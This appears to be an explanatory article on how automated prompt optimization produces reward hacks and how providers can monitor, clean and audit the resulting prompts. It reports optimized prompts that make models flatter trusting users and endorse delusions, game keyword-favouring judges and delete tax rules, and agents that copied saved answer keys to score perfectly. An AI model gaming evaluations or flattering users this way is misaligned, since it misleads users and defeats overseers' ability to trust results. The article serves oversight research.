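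The researchers chose hacks that a model can carry out without planning. A model can agree with a user or leave out a criticism without reasoning about it, but a prompt normally has to describe the strategy for the executor to follow it. Hacks that need planning, such as complicated ways to cheat on coding tests, often show up in a model's reasoning, and Biddulph and Carroll don't expect prompts to reveal more about those hacks than the reasoning does.

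Two people checked the automated judgments by making the same 120 decisions about whether a text described a hack or an answer was one. The language models matched their labels in 211 of 240 comparisons, or 88%, and the two people agreed with each other 93% of the time. The largest error on prompts was in Targeted Sycophancy, where both people found a hack in 11 of 15 prompts and the monitor caught eight of those 11. In the three it missed, agreement depended on the topic or tone of the belief instead of the user's trust. One told the executor to treat fears of surveillance as "real, credible threats".

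A prompt written for one trusting customer might be just as easy to miss. The published example is obvious because it sorts users into believers and skeptics, which a prompt for one customer would not need to do. An instruction to take this customer's concerns seriously could have the same effect and would look like an ordinary preference for warmth.

### Without telling the optimizer to hack

In three of the four versions of the experiment, including the one that produced the "Believer" prompt, the researchers told the optimizer to look for reward hacks. They did so because the models writing the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest any. A provider improving a customer's assistant would have no reason to give this instruction, so the version without it is closer to ordinary use.

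Leaving it out made almost no difference to recall in Hinted MMLU. In the other two environments, GEPA found the hack much less often, and only one run in each produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60%. In Word Chain, recall for that run's prompts was 0.32, so the monitor missed about two thirds of the hacked answers. This is weak evidence because it comes from one run, but it suggests that ordinary prompt optimization may produce fewer hacks, and prompts that describe them less openly.

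An optimized prompt also doesn't need to mention a fault the executor already has. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the executor rarely criticized its own work whatever the prompt, so the optimizer didn't need to discourage it from doing so. Likewise, if a base model already flatters its users, a customer's prompt may contain nothing about flattery, and the provider would have to examine the model's answers to find the flattery.

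### Deleting the offending instructions

Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro remove the hacking instructions from optimized prompts and keep the rest. In one Targeted Sycophancy prompt, it deleted the rules for identifying trusting users and encouraging their beliefs. It kept the instructions to reject the belief with sympathy and recommend professional support, which then applied to all users. On average, this cleaning reduced hacking and raised the true reward, but lowered the flawed reward that GEPA had maximized.

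Gemini had a description of the hack it was supposed to remove. The researchers repeated the test with only a general instruction to remove strategies that exploit a flaw in the grading. The results were very similar in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, but not in Word Chain:

| Word Chain prompt | Hacking rate | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Cleaned, with the hack described | 0.25 | 0.49 |
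| Cleaned, without the description | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Without the description, Gemini left instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" in place. Gemini hadn't been told that every user had asked for a critique, and the instruction looks harmless without that context. Whoever cleans a customer's prompt, or audits it for drift, needs a record of the customer's requests.

Even when Gemini was told about the hack, the executor still hacked in a quarter of Word Chain answers. Cleaning the prompt sometimes leaves indirect cues. In Targeted Sycophancy, a style rule recommending jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" was enough to make the executor support delusions with pseudoscience.

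Agrawal and colleagues produced a more extreme example by having GEPA search for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. The resulting prompt included facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the final-answer placeholder instead of the answer itself. A reader would notice that the trivia didn't belong, but would be unlikely to guess how much it lowered accuracy. A provider therefore has to test a cleaned prompt as well as read it.

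Shorter prompts make suspicious instructions easier to spot. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model propose passages to remove, then measured the reward without them. Prompts could lose more than half their length and keep at least 95% of their reward, with no loss of recall. A Word Chain prompt shrank from 1,787 characters to 663, and its reward rose from 0.63 to 0.65.

### Fewer model calls, but often less reward

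Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the executor as GEPA did, not counting GEPA's calls to the model that rewrites the prompt, which is more expensive but runs much less often. But reinforcement learning earned a higher reward than any prompt in two of the three environments. The difference may be small for simple style preferences, since stored memory performed as well as separate weights for each user in OpenClaw-RL.

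GEPA can also learn from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. When the researchers showed it such a model's answers, the average final reward in Word Chain rose by 0.18. Training the weights first gives up the savings, but a provider could use this method to audit a customer's existing adapter. GEPA would look for a prompt that makes the base model behave like the customized one, and the auditor could read that prompt as a hypothesis about what the adapter had learned. A commenter on *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* suggested comparing the two models' activations to find what the prompt had missed, but Biddulph and Carroll don't report trying this.

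### When nobody reads the prompt

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimizers for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In one case, the judge favored explanations containing certain keywords. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects.

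In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a model's entire rubric for rating code with a placeholder. The model then wrote answers that the evaluation program couldn't interpret, so the program recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 for every quality. These ratings happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the model's earlier ones, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected this prompt as the best. Anyone who opened the prompt would have seen the problem, but only a human audit caught it.

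A faulty label marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent had correctly reported the omission, but the optimizer treated the report as an error because it contradicted the label, and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Someone who read only the new prompt could easily miss that the rules were gone, but comparing it with the previous version would reveal the deletion immediately.

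Another failure would not have appeared in the prompt. Some agents found saved answer keys among their files and copied the answers. They scored 100% on six test suites, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% when Wahi removed their access to the files. Wahi discovered the cheating because one suite contained a faulty case that required the agent to report an ordinary period as a serious violation. No agent would do that without copying the answer, so a perfect score was evidence of cheating. Wahi now plants impossible cases deliberately.

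Wahi's report shows that these failures happen, but not how often. Most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, each result came from a single run, and outsiders can't inspect the systems. *PREFPO* (2026), a paper on another prompt optimizer, reports that a separate language-model judge flagged 37.2% of PREFPO's prompts for gaming the evaluation criteria, compared with 85.8% of those written by an older optimizer, TextGrad. TextGrad's prompts also grew to as much as 14.7 times their original length, which makes them harder to review.

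### Prompts for many customers

The "Believer" prompt is about 3,500 characters long and takes perhaps two and a half minutes to read. Reading a prompt that long for each of 100,000 customers would take one person about two years of full-time work. An automated monitor could read them first. In Targeted Sycophancy, the monitor wrongly flagged two of the 47 prompts that caused little hacking, or about 4%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 4,000 customers' prompts, which one person could read in about four weeks. But this monitor was checking for a known hack, and one checking for any unwanted change would probably wrongly flag more.

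Once a reviewer finds a harmful instruction in one customer's prompt, the provider can search every other customer's prompt for similar wording. If many contain it, the provider can examine the judge they share. The provider can also compare versions of a prompt to find when the instruction appeared, then delete it. Customers can review their own prompts too.

Readable text is also easier to leak. GEPA's second model reads the customer's requests and the executor's answers, and may copy names, addresses or medical details into the prompt. It may also record its own conclusions about the customer, such as that they follow AI advice without checking it. A fraudster would find that note valuable, and the customer would not welcome it.

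Wahi's system requires examples in prompts to use placeholders for names, identifiers and dates. A language model also checks each addition and rejects text that repeats roughly ten or more consecutive words from a training case. These rules suit a prompt meant for thousands of contracts, but a personal assistant may need to know the name of its user's doctor. A provider could store such facts separately and let auditors search only the general instructions, but auditors would then miss any harmful instruction the optimizer had written among the private facts.
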